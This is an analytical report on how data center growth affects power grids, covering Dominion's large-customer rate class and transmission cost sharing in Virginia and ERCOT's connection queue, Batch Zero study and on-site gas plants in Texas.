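| Electric service agreement | A contracted capacity, a tariff and collateral | 9.8 GW |

S&P Global reported that the 47 GW pipeline was up from about 40 GW in December 2024. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* that it had reached 54.9 GW by the end of October 2026, with more than 12 GW under service agreements, so most of it is still at an earlier stage. The $250,000 deposit comes to $2.50 per kW for a 100 MW project, which is too little to show that a developer is serious.

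Dominion expects to supply far less than 54.9 GW. In January it forecast that data centers would draw 16.6 GW by 2046, up from 4 GW at the system's peak in 2025. It bases the forecast on statistical models of its customers' metered use since 2013, then compares the result with signed contracts. Blackwell argues that the service agreements and construction authorizations, which total 16.9 GW, support the forecast through 2045.

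That comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets contracted capacity against actual demand. Data centers held service agreements for 9.8 GW in July 2025 but drew only 4 GW at that year's peak, or 41%. At the same rate, 16.9 GW of contracts would produce about 7 GW of demand. The rate should rise as new buildings fill up, but even at 70% the contracts would produce only about 12 GW. To reach 16.6 GW, Dominion would need many of the projects still at the study stage, or others that nobody has proposed yet. Nobody has committed to those projects, though enough of them could easily be built within twenty years.

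### The plants Dominion wants to build

In October 2026 Dominion filed a long-range plan with nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than its current gas capacity in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* describes a proposal for a single 3 GW gas plant to power data centers. The plant would test the limits of the Virginia Clean Economy Act, which requires Dominion to stop generating electricity from fossil fuels by 2045, with an exception for reliability. A gas plant that opened in 2033 would have only 12 years to earn back its cost before the deadline, so either customers would have to pay it off quickly or Dominion would need the exception to keep running it.

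Dominion is also going ahead with a gas plant in Chesterfield County, near Richmond, which the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) approved in November 2025. The company estimated the cost at $1.47 billion before financing and told the SCC that no other resource could meet peak demand by 2030. It asked to recover financing costs through a rider while it builds the plant, so customers would start paying before the plant produced any power.

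Shareholders finance about 52% of Dominion's assets, and the SCC lets the company earn 9.8% a year on their money. On a $1.47 billion plant, that is about $75 million of profit in the first full year, which customers pay whether the plant serves data centers or sits idle.

### The rate class for very large customers

The Virginia State Corporation Commission created the new class, called GS-5, in its November 2025 order on Dominion's rates. The class covers customers that need at least 25 MW at one site and whose average use is at least 75% of their peak use. Most large data centers should meet the second test because they run day and night.

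| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Length of contract | 14 years, including up to four years to build up to full use |
| Minimum payment for transmission and distribution | 85% of contracted capacity |
| Minimum payment for generation | 60% of contracted capacity |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, up to 70% less for customers with good credit, falling by one-fourteenth a year |
| Leaving early | The customer owes the minimum payments for the rest of the contract |
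| Reducing the contract | 20% at no cost, and another 30% if another customer takes it over, each with 36 months' notice |

The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers who both sign their service agreement and start service on or after 1 January 2027. That gave developers a reason to sign in 2026, so some of the increase in service agreements since the order may come from companies avoiding the new terms.

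The minimum payments apply more widely, though customers that Dominion served before 2016 are exempt. New customers owe the generation minimum even if they buy their electricity from another supplier. The SCC reasoned that Dominion still has to plan and build for them because they could come back to Dominion.

### A 100 MW customer that uses half its power

Suppose a data center contracts for 100 MW but never draws more than 50 MW. In this made-up example, Dominion charges it $7 per kW each month for transmission and distribution and $10 per kW for generation.

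| Monthly charge | If it paid only for 50 MW | What it owes under GS-5 | If it used all 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission and distribution | $350,000 | $595,000 (for 85 MW) | $700,000 |
| Generation | $500,000 | $600,000 (for 60 MW) | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $850,000 | $1,195,000 | $1,700,000 |

The customer uses half of its 100 MW and pays 70% of the full fixed charges, plus the fuel cost of the energy it uses. The shortfall of $505,000 a month is about $6 million a year. If Dominion had built enough to supply all 100 MW and had no other use for the spare capacity, other customers might have to cover that amount. While PJM is short of supply, Dominion could probably sell the spare generation, but it would have much more trouble finding another use for a half-used line to one site.

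After 36 months' notice, the customer could cut its contract to 80 MW at no cost. It would then owe $976,000 a month ($476,000 for 68 MW of wires and $500,000 for the 50 MW of generation it uses), which would leave households with less protection.

If the company instead closed the data center with ten years left on the original contract, it would owe an exit fee of about $143 million. By then, Dominion would hold about $107 million in collateral, or as little as $32 million if the company had good credit. Dominion's ability to collect the rest would depend on the customer's finances, which matters most when the customer is a developer whose single tenant has left.

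The 85% wires minimum should also lead developers to request less capacity. Data centers drew about 41% of their contracted capacity at the 2025 peak, so a typical customer subject to the minimum would pay for about twice the transmission capacity it uses. The SCC is letting existing customers reduce their contracted capacity once without penalty before the new rules begin. Dominion's pipeline could therefore shrink in 2027 even if no developer cancels a project.

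### Costs that GS-5 does not cover

The generation minimum does not cover what Dominion pays for capacity in PJM's auctions. In the example above, capacity for the customer's unused 50 MW would cost about $5.6 million a year at the latest auction price. Dominion might not have to buy all of that capacity, but PJM uses forecasts made years ahead to set how much Dominion must buy.

Virginia lawmakers considered a fix, Senate Bill 253, in early 2026. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026) says the bill would have Dominion propose charging GS-5 customers for all of the utility's net capacity purchases. This would strongly protect households from auction prices. It might also overcharge data centers, since Dominion also buys capacity to serve growth in other customer classes and to replace its own retired plants.

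Some large customers pay market prices for generation instead of Dominion's standard rates. When market prices are low, these customers can pay less toward the cost of Dominion's plants than they would under standard rates. The SCC didn't set a fixed limit on how many customers may do this, but it told Dominion to keep their demand within the amount of power the company has to buy on the market anyway.

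GS-5 also leaves out customers below 25 MW and those with less steady electricity use. A minimum payment can't undo the effect of data centers on wholesale prices.

The evidence in the SCC's order is mixed on whether these customers have covered the cost of serving them. Dominion calculated its profit from each class as a percentage of the value of the equipment that serves that class. The customers who will move to GS-5 produced a return of 6.28% in 2024, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, and 3.01% on transmission alone. The other customers in their old class, GS-4, produced 20.75% overall.

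This appears to contradict JLARC's 2024 finding that data centers were paying their full costs. The difference may partly be because the old class included other large customers, whose high payments improved the average. The figures also depend on how Dominion divides shared equipment among classes, and the SCC has told the company to develop alternative methods. But the 3% return on transmission is low enough to suggest a real problem.

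### How PJM and Virginia share the cost of transmission lines

PJM splits the cost of the largest new lines it plans, generally those of 500 kilovolts or more, in half. It spreads one half across all its zones according to their peak demand and assigns the other to the zones whose customers use the line most, based on a model of power flows. For smaller lines, it uses only the power-flow model. When a utility builds a line for its own local needs, outside PJM's regional plan, customers in that utility's zone pay the full cost.

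Suppose a $1 billion, 500-kilovolt line serves data centers in northern Virginia. If Dominion's zone has 15% of PJM's peak demand and accounts for 80% of the flow on the line, its customers would pay $75 million of the half allocated by peak demand and $400 million of the half allocated by flow. Customers elsewhere in PJM, including households in Maryland and New Jersey, would pay the other $525 million. By the same rule, Virginians help pay for large lines in other states.

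Dominion pays PJM for transmission at FERC-approved rates and recovers the cost through base rates and a charge called Rider T1, according to a 2023 order by the Virginia State Corporation Commission. Dominion has divided the Rider T1 cost among customer classes by their share of demand during the peak hour of each month.

That method works well when the system is stable but badly when it is growing quickly. Suppose existing lines cost $1.6 billion a year and serve a peak of 16 GW, or $100 per kW. New data centers then add 4 GW and need lines that cost another $1 billion a year. The average rises to $130 per kW, so the data centers pay $520 million a year and other customers' bills rise by the remaining $480 million. A different measure of demand would change these amounts somewhat, but it would still average the cost of the old and new lines. *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission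 cost allocation* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes an SCC attorney making this point, saying that a "glaring cross-class subsidization" would remain under any of the methods proposed.

On 31 July 2026 the SCC decided that new large customers must pay up front for the substations and transmission lines that connect them, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*. If a customer pays $50 million for its own line, that sum never enters Dominion's rate base, so other customers don't pay the cost or a return on it, and Dominion's shareholders don't earn that return.

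Dominion and the technology companies wanted regulators to wait and see how GS-5 worked, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* reports that Amazon opposed mandatory payments, while Google supported voluntary ones. A voluntary system would probably recover money mainly from companies that got something in return, such as the faster connection Amazon proposed.

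Data centers will now pay directly for the transmission lines that serve only them. The governor's chief energy officer said they would pay for the transmission costs they cause, but the SCC has not decided who should pay for upgrades farther away on the shared network, which may cost much more. It could charge GS-5 customers for some of these upgrades, extend the up-front payments or leave the policy as it is. Piedmont Environmental Council's *The Virginia State Corporation Commission takes important first step* (2026) puts the remaining data center costs in the billions. According to Kiser's *Virginia Commission Orders Dominion to Develop Data Center Cost Plan* (2026), the SCC gave Dominion 90 days to amend its policy on new connections and 120 days to report on a broader approach. Thrasher's *Virginia energy plan targets rising power demand, affordability and data-center costs* (2026)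 reports that on 1 October the state published an energy plan that would also hold data centers responsible for added grid costs.

### Why advocates from five states objected

Virginia can decide how to divide Dominion's share of a transmission line's cost among Virginians, but it has no say over the share that PJM assigns to other states. Regulators in those states can't refuse the charge either, because FERC approves it. A household in Maryland can therefore end up paying for a line that Virginia data centers need.

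FERC has that power, but its June 2026 order on large loads did not address who pays for network upgrades. Howland reported that the advocates told FERC in July it was failing to protect customers from these costs. Their complaint is persuasive up to a point, because faster connections would make new lines necessary sooner while the old cost-sharing rules stayed in place.

A fair rule would still be hard to write. A large line usually makes the grid more reliable for many customers, and engineers often can't say how much of it a particular data center made necessary. Charging data centers for the whole line could make them pay for repairs the utility would have needed anyway. But the sums are large enough to justify an attempt. Customers in seven PJM states took on $4.3 billion in costs for data center connections in 2024, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues report another $2.5 billion of similar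 projects pending for 2025.

### How much household bills may rise

In December 2024, JLARC estimated that data center growth would add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's generation and transmission costs by 2040, before inflation. That would be an increase of 16% to 41% from 2023.

JLARC's consultants modeled one case in which developers build as many data centers as they want, doubling Virginia's electricity demand within about ten years, and another with half that growth. Both cases require a lot of construction, and JLARC doubted that utilities could build fast enough for the first. The estimate also predates GS-5, the 2026 transmission order and most of the rise in PJM's capacity prices. The new rules should reduce households' share of the cost, while higher capacity prices and more expensive equipment raise the cost itself.

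Dominion's rates have already risen. In 2025 the company asked for $822 million more in base rates for 2026 and another $345 million for 2027. The State Corporation Commission (SCC) allowed $566 million and $210 million. For a household using 1,000 kWh a month, that adds $11.24 to the monthly bill in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. Much of the argument was about shareholders' return. Dominion wanted 10.4%, but the SCC set it at 9.8%, which saved customers about $65 million in 2026.

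Many Virginians told the SCC they suspected the increase was mainly a subsidy for data centers. The order does not quantify data centers' share of the increase, and it cites the rising cost of labor and materials. But the SCC excluded some of Dominion's planned spending on data centers. It counted only projects whose developers had signed, or were about to sign, a service agreement or a construction authorization. This keeps households from paying in advance for projects still at the study stage, although Dominion can recover the cost later if it has to build more.

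Customers pay for fuel on top of base rates. In September 2026 the SCC approved bonds to recover $1 billion that Dominion had spent on fuel but not yet collected from customers (Locke, 2026, *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*). With the bonds, customers avoid a sudden increase but pay interest. The debt depends on fuel prices as well as electricity demand, so data centers are at most one of its causes.

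Long-range projections are much higher than JLARC's estimate because they include every cause of rising costs. In one from late 2025, the typical monthly Dominion bill rises from $159.57 to $289.26 by 2035 and $375.58 by 2045. If those figures include inflation of 2.5% a year, the bill would reach about $226 in 2025 dollars by 2035 and hardly change over the next decade. The real increase of about $66 a month by 2035 would also have to pay for wind and solar farms, new gas plants and the replacement of old equipment.

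Locke (2026) reports in *Data center demand surges* that Dominion's October 2026 plan has bills rising by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is adjusted for inflation, which at 2.5% a year would alone add about $102 to a $160 bill over the same period. JLARC's range, though two years old, is still the best guide to what data centers themselves might add.

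### Cooperatives and Appalachian Power

GS-5 applies only to Dominion's customers, so it won't cover data centers in the cooperatives' territories, where JLARC expected most of the growth. The cooperatives can use contracts to pass the cost of the energy they buy on PJM's market to the data centers, which protects their other members if the contracts are strict enough. A small cooperative would be in serious financial trouble if a data center that used more electricity than all its other customers combined stopped paying.

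Growth in a cooperative's territory can still affect the bills of Dominion's households through transmission costs. Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, for example, has a substation near Google data centers in Ashburn that uses Dominion's transmission lines. Dominion and the SCC's staff still have to define which facilities the new up-front payments will cover.

Appalachian Power, which serves western Virginia, has far fewer data centers than Dominion. It shares a PJM transmission zone with its sister company Ohio Power, so data centers in Ohio may raise its customers' bills more than those near Washington do.

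### Do large customers lower everyone's rates?

Data centers can lower household rates by sharing fixed costs, but only if the new demand costs less to serve than the current average. The best example Rivera Rivota and colleagues give is the California utility PG&E, whose grid runs at only 45% of its capacity. By one estimate, each gigawatt of data centers there could cut household bills by 1% to 2%.

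One analysis found that a typical 100 MW data center in Virginia and three other states pays $3.4 million a year more than it costs to serve, and projected that this surplus would reach $6.1 million by 2030. If every 100 MW of Dominion's 4 GW data center peak produced $3.4 million, the total would be $136 million a year, or about $4 a month for each of the company's 2.7 million customers. That saving would be much smaller than the increase JLARC expects.

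The argument that growth holds prices down depends on spare capacity at the hours of highest demand. A grid that uses half its capacity on average can still reach its limit on a winter morning, when data centers also draw power. Dominion ran out of transmission capacity in part of Loudoun County in 2022, and it now wants to build more gas capacity than it already has in the state. New customers therefore probably cost more to serve than existing ones. The earlier evidence for the argument comes mostly from years when utilities were replacing old equipment.

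Households can pay more even if the average rate stays flat. Carter and colleagues found that the total cost of running the US grid in 2035 was 13% to 15% higher in their high-growth case for data centers than in their baseline. Electricity sales also grew, so the average rate hardly changed, but commercial rates, which include data centers, fell by about 3% while household rates rose by about 2%. They assumed no new rules or pledges that make data centers pay more, so GS-5 and Virginia's transmission order could reduce the difference.

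Those rules work best while the data centers stay open. Power plants and lines can last 40 to 50 years, but a GS-5 contract lasts 14. A data center that signs in 2028 and is still running in 2042 will go on making minimum payments and sharing the fixed costs. If it closes when its contract ends, it will owe nothing more, and Dominion's other customers could be paying for a power plant built to serve it into the 2070s.

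## ERCOT's connection queue and the growth of on-site gas power

By June 2026 developers had asked to connect about 474 GW of large loads to the ERCOT grid, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever served. Only about 6 GW was drawing power in April. ERCOT is switching from studying each request separately to studying them jointly, starting with a study called Batch Zero. The governor interrupted that study in August by ordering an audit of the queue. Some developers are avoiding the wait by building gas plants at their sites.

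### A queue of mostly unstudied requests

ERCOT treats a customer as a large load if it would need 75 MW or more at a single site. About 90% of the 474 GW in the queue is for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators. The queue held 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

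ERCOT (2026) broke the queue down by stage in its monthly report for April. The queue totaled 445.8 GW at the time, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Stage in April 2026 | Capacity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Connection requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to start, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
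| Drawing power | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

For each gigawatt drawing power, developers had requested another 54 GW without submitting a study. The 5.9 GW figure slightly overstates real demand. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the figure is the sum of the highest demand each site has ever reached, although the sites peaked at different times.

Latitude Media reported that experts suspect many duplicate requests here too, so the 321 GW is weak evidence of future demand. The 31 GW in the last three stages is better evidence, though it includes cryptocurrency mines and factories as well as data centers.

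### Why ERCOT stopped studying projects one at a time

Under the old process, the company that owned the local transmission lines studied each project and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) calls this process inadequate. Each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, and repeating those studies cost money and caused delays.

Suppose the lines in one area can carry another 500 MW, and two data centers of 400 MW each want to connect there. Engineers who study each project alone will find that it fits, but connecting one leaves only 100 MW for the other, so the other's study is wrong. ERCOT had designed the study process for 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), and by 2026 it had several hundred.

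In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies all the eligible projects together and produces a single plan for new transmission lines. The PUCT approved the rules on 18 June 2026. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first US grid operator to study large customers and allocate grid capacity among them in this way. Batch Zero allocates transmission capacity but does not directly add power plants.

### Who qualifies and how capacity is shared out

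To enter Batch Zero, a project generally needed a completed study under the old process and a computer model of how its equipment would behave on the grid, both by 10 July. Developers also had to show that they controlled their sites, for example with a deed, a lease or an option to buy. Projects whose share of capacity is still undecided must provide security of $50,000 per MW. That is $5 million for a 100 MW data center, 20 times the deposit that Dominion requires for its initial study.

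ERCOT sorts the eligible projects into two groups. A "base load" project keeps the capacity that earlier studies found for it. A "studied load" has to share whatever capacity remains. Vegas gave these preliminary totals for late July:

| Status | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, group undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW |
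| Left out for lack of a computer model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Left out for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

The new requirements removed about 59% of the requested capacity before the joint study began. The remaining capacity, roughly 205 GW, is still more than twice ERCOT's record demand. Enverus, an energy consultancy, assessed the readiness of 197 projects and expected only 55, totaling 21.7 GW, to enter Batch Zero. Enverus tracks fewer projects than ERCOT does, but the gap between 21.7 GW and 205 GW is large enough to suggest that many eligible projects are far from construction.

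ERCOT will tell each studied project how many megawatts it may draw each year from 2028 to 2032. A 600 MW campus might receive 200 MW in 2028, 400 MW in 2030 and its full request in 2032, or it might have to wait for the next batch. Developers then have until about June 2027 to post financial security and prove they control enough land.

A project can use more of the existing grid in two ways. A developer that builds its own power plant can subtract the plant's output from the transmission capacity it needs, so a 500 MW data center with a 300 MW plant might need only 200 MW. A developer can also connect before all the new lines are ready if it lets ERCOT automatically reduce the data center's demand whenever nearby lines are full. *The Texas Flex* (Rhodes and Weber, 2026) argues for this kind of connect-and-manage approach, which ERCOT already uses for power plants.

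### The governor's audit

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center in the queue. Developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid, according to Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. In a presentation to the PUCT, ERCOT (2026) said the pause affected 17 projects whose developers had completed every other step and hoped to start by the end of the year. The developers expect these projects to need a total of 6,608 MW within five years, more than all the large loads that were drawing power in April.

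Smaller projects can still connect. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and mines of 25 to 75 MW waiting to connect, totaling about 8,766 MW. Their developers have to answer questions about the projects' effects on the community but do not have to stop work, which gives companies a reason to keep a site just below 75 MW.

| Date | Step in Batch Zero |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2026 | Deadline for studies and computer models |
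| 3 September 2026 | ERCOT issues conditional classifications, planned for 7 August |
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT's audit reports are due |
| 17 December 2026 | The PUCT meets |
| 9 April 2027 | Study results and yearly allocations are due |
| June 2027 | Planned deadline for developers to commit |
| Summer 2027 | Applications open for the next batch |
| Fall 2027 | ERCOT publishes the final transmission plan |

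The September classifications are conditional because a project can still fail the audit, have uncorrected faults in its computer model or need an exception that the PUCT refuses, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). For the audit, ERCOT asks for purchase orders, construction contracts and other documents that support developers' assurances, and it may inspect sites due to start soon. Only about 18% of the first 290 computer models that ERCOT reviewed were acceptable as submitted.

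The April deadline looks difficult to meet. ERCOT had planned to start the study by 2 September, which would have left about seven months to finish. The Texas Lawbook reported a temporary pause in the study during the audit but said the date for the results had not changed. If ERCOT waits for the PUCT's December meeting, it will have less than four months. ERCOT told the PUCT in August that it did not yet know how the delay would affect the study.

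### BloombergNEF's verdict on connection policies

In November, BloombergNEF concluded that Batch Zero had "yet to produce evidence of positive impact." That is accurate, but no project could have received an allocation by then, so the lack of evidence is little indication of whether Batch Zero will work.

BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and found most of the policies too new to judge on speed or emissions. The evidence was strongest for financial commitments, such as those in Ohio Power's tariff. Requiring projects to be at an advanced stage is simple and puts little burden on serious developers, but BloombergNEF found minimal evidence that strict requirements speed up connections.

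Batch Zero combines the security deposit and the audit with its joint study, so its early effect on the queue will be hard to interpret. If a quarter of the eligible capacity left the queue in 2027, the cause could be the deposit or the audit. The joint study will have succeeded if the allocations remain valid and ERCOT has to restudy projects less often.

To ration scarce grid capacity, Singapore favors data centers that serve national objectives, Spain ranks applications on sustainability, and German grid operators give more weight to readiness. Batch Zero is closest to the German approach. It has no test of whether a data center is useful to Texas or runs on clean power, though the governor's questions about communities could lead to one.

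### ERCOT's forecast and BloombergNEF's 22%

ERCOT builds its long-term demand forecast from figures that the wires companies submit. The preliminary April 2026 forecast has peak demand reaching about 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, according to a notice from ERCOT (2026). To reach the 2029 figure, the grid would have to add about 62 GW of demand a year, more than six times the 10 GW that BloombergNEF gives as the national record for connecting data centers.

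ERCOT did not believe the figures either. Utility Dive reported that it expected a peak of 90,500 to 98,000 MW in summer 2026, compared with about 112,000 MW in the preliminary forecast. Demand reached 91,308 MW on 22 July, a record at the time.

In May ERCOT proposed two ways of reducing the forecast, one of which would discount planned data centers and mines according to how many similar projects had started drawing power. The PUCT also let ERCOT lower the companies' figures in 2025, though a commissioner told staff "I want to see your work," according to S&P Global. This year's adjustment depends on the Batch Zero classifications, so the audit has delayed it. After 2026, only large loads with a qualifying signed connection agreement will count in the forecast, according to an ERCOT presentation (2026).

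The best available figure is Vegas's July estimate of roughly 175 GW by 2032, reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026). This is less than half the preliminary forecast but may still be too high. ERCOT may have reached it by adding the 65 GW of projects eligible as base load to its base forecast of 111 GW, which gives 176 GW. If so, the estimate assumes that every one of those projects will open and draw all the power it requested. If they drew only 41% of that power, as Dominion's data centers did at the 2025 peak, they would add 27 GW, for a peak of about 138 GW.

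BloombergNEF's forecast that data centers will use 22% of ERCOT's electricity in 2035 implies a peak closer to the lower one. If other customers have a peak of 111 GW and average 60% of that, they would use about 583 TWh a year. Data centers would need about 164 TWh to reach 22% of the total. That is a steady load of about 19 GW, which would raise the peak to about 130 GW.

With Vegas's 175 GW, data centers would use about 44% of ERCOT's electricity in 2032, twice the share BloombergNEF forecasts for 2035. This assumes that data centers running steadily account for nine-tenths of the extra 64 GW.

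Reaching 22% would also take only a small part of the queue. At 62% utilization, a steady 19 GW of demand would require about 30 GW of data centers, which is 7% of the roughly 427 GW that developers have requested. Some of that 30 GW is already running.

### How a shortage would appear in Texas

In PJM, an expected shortage raises the capacity auction price about two years in advance. ERCOT's nearest equivalent to that auction is the *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report*, which compares expected supply with expected demand. A low margin is a warning, but it doesn't require anyone to buy more supply. Buyers pay for the shortage later, through very high energy prices in the hours when spare capacity runs low.

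Investors have to decide in advance whether there will be enough high-priced hours. For example, suppose a gas plant has fixed costs of $120,000 per MW a year, about what a plant earns from PJM's latest capacity price. In ERCOT, it could cover those costs in 24 hours at $5,000 per MWh above its fuel cost, or in 240 hours at $500. In a mild year, it might not cover them. Investors in a plant that takes five years to build are therefore betting on prices in the 2030s, which depend heavily on how many data centers open.

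Texas may not leave the outcome entirely to prices. ERCOT is preparing possible market changes in case the grid is likely to miss the state's reliability standard, according to Hobbs (2026) in *System Planning and Weatherization Update*. The assessment that would show whether a miss is likely is also on hold until the adjusted forecast is ready.

### Is the grid likely to come under strain from 2028?

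In December 2025 BloombergNEF warned that data centers could strain the Texas grid as soon as 2028, even though it expected solar generation to triple over the next decade and battery capacity to grow from 10 GW to 40 GW by 2035, Axios reported.

ERCOT's latest reserve report, from the same month, points to a similar date. Its summer and winter reserve margins fall significantly each year through 2030 and become a real concern from 2028, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). The PUCT let ERCOT skip the May 2026 edition because a delayed report would have duplicated the next one, according to ERCOT (2026). The audit could delay the December edition as well.

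The reserve report is weak evidence because its forecast includes many uncertain large loads. BloombergNEF's warning has a firmer basis because it assumed only 14 GW of data centers in Texas by 2035 and did not depend on an inflated queue. BloombergNEF has since raised its national forecast by 83%.

ERCOT met record demand comfortably in the summer of 2026. When demand hit its record at about 5 p.m. on 22 July, ERCOT had more than 20,000 MW to spare and did not need to ask Texans to save power. Solar farms supplied more than 45% of the electricity at times, and batteries discharged a record 11,980 MW that day. High demand also lasted well beyond the July heat wave. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks exceeded the 2023 record for six weeks.

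That spare capacity could shrink quickly. Besides the 17 paused projects, ERCOT expects six large loads to start in early 2027, and another 17 may qualify to start that spring. Together, these 40 projects have requested about 15.4 GW, more than three-quarters of the margin on 22 July. They would probably draw much less than that at first, and new supply will arrive in the meantime. But these projects are near the end of the process, so they are a much better guide to 2028 than the 474 GW queue.

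The type of new supply matters too. Before the audit, ERCOT expected 3.9 GW of large loads and 4.0 GW of generation to start in the last quarter of 2026, according to Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). The generation consisted of about 2.1 GW of solar, 0.7 GW of wind, 1.1 GW of batteries and no gas. That could roughly balance the new demand on a July afternoon, but not at 10 p.m., when the data centers would still be running without any solar output.

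Batteries can cover a few hours after sunset, but covering a cold winter night is harder. The batteries in ERCOT's queue would last about 2.4 hours on average at full output. If 10 GW of data centers ran on batteries alone through 14 hours of darkness, they would need 140 GWh, or about 58 GW of such batteries. In practice, wind and gas plants would supply much of that power, unless extreme cold disabled them as it did in February 2021.

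More gas plants are coming, but slowly. In 2026, a 459 MW plant in Freestone County won approval for commercial operation. It was the first project to do so with support from the Texas Energy Fund, a state program that finances power plants. Developers have asked to connect about 78 GW of gas, compared with 162 GW of solar and 171 GW of storage, and many of these plants may never be built. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the large loads in the queue to lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Most of those loads will probably not be operating by then anyway.

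Grid strain in 2028 is therefore plausible, especially on summer evenings and winter nights. The audit may delay it by keeping data centers off the grid for longer. But the pause doesn't help investors in new power plants, who need to know which data centers will buy their power.

### Why developers build their own gas plants

Developers can earn so much from opening a data center early that many will pay for a power plant to avoid waiting for the grid. They mostly choose gas because, as BloombergNEF notes, renewable power takes more land and is harder to turn on when needed.

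Enverus's Texas dataset includes 23 projects that have bypassed ERCOT's queue with on-site generation. They total about 12 GW, an average of about 520 MW each. Few such plants are running yet, and the performance problems at the Stargate campus in Abilene are a reason not to assume the 12 GW will arrive on time. Virginia's nearest counterpart is Dominion's proposed 3 GW gas plant for data centers, although the utility would own it.

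Gas developers also filed nearly all of the 14 GW of new generation requests in ERCOT's ordinary queue in the two weeks to 10 July 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026). These plants could help supply all customers on the grid, unlike a plant that serves only one data center.

If it works, on-site power greatly reduces the strain on the grid. If the 12 GW of data centers drew all their power from ERCOT instead, they would use up more than half of the margin the grid had on 22 July and would need new transmission lines. But a plant without a grid connection cannot send power to other Texans in an emergency, and the relief may be temporary because many developers plan to connect later.

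### Emissions and gas demand

On-site gas plants emit more greenhouse gas per unit of electricity than the grids where developers are building them, according to BloombergNEF. If developers built and ran every plant announced for US data centers, the plants would emit 345 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. BloombergNEF also says they would increase emissions by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Since 345 million tons is far more than 10% of that total, the 10% probably counts only the emissions beyond those that grid power would have caused.

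If the November total covers about the same 124 GW of plants that developers had announced by July, each gigawatt would emit about 2.8 million tons a year, and the 12 GW in Texas would emit about 33 million. The net increase would be smaller, because plants on the ERCOT grid also burn gas to serve new customers, particularly at night.

At 70% utilization, 12 GW of these plants would produce about 74 TWh a year. Assuming they use 8.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, a reasonable figure for a mix of efficient and simpler plants, they would burn about 1.7 billion cubic feet a day, or roughly 2% of current US gas use. That demand could raise fuel costs for the gas plants that often set ERCOT's electricity price, so Texans could pay more for electricity because of data centers that never connect to their grid.

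BloombergNEF's larger concern is that temporary plants will become permanent. Once a developer has paid for a plant, running it makes sense whenever fuel and upkeep cost less than grid power. If a plant costs $35 per MWh to run, a developer with a grid connection would save money by shutting it down on a sunny afternoon when grid power costs $5 and running it in the evening when grid power costs $90. A data center that did this would draw less from ERCOT's grid in the hours when supply is tightest. A data center that never gets a connection would have to burn gas even at noon, when nearby solar farms have spare power.

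## Texas's large-load law and who pays for new lines

Data centers that want to connect to the ERCOT grid must comply with Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in June 2025. The law sets conditions for connecting, lets ERCOT reduce large customers' use of the grid in an emergency, and orders the PUCT to reconsider how Texans share the cost of high-voltage lines. The PUCT adopted a connection rule in September 2026 that was weaker than its first proposal. Its rule on transmission costs, which could affect household bills much more, is due by the end of December.

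| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fees, site control and other conditions for connecting | Final, adopted 18 September 2026 |
| Deals between data centers and existing power plants | Final, with a first case decided in July 2026 |
| Which planned data centers count in ERCOT's forecasts | Final |
| Transmission charges and minimum payments | Proposed in July 2026, due by 31 December |
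| Payments to large customers for cutting use in emergencies | Apparently still pending |

### Conditions for connecting

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers any new or expanded connection that would take total demand at one site above 75 MW. A data center that grows from 60 to 80 MW has to comply, while a new one of 70 MW does not. The PUCT may lower that threshold but not raise it. City-owned utilities and cooperatives can add their own conditions.

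A developer must pay a flat fee of at least $100,000 for an initial study of the transmission lines, and any unused part counts toward later costs at the same site. The developer must also show that it owns or leases the land, or has another legal interest that the PUCT accepts. Finally, it must make a financial commitment toward the lines it needs, for example by posting security for each megawatt.

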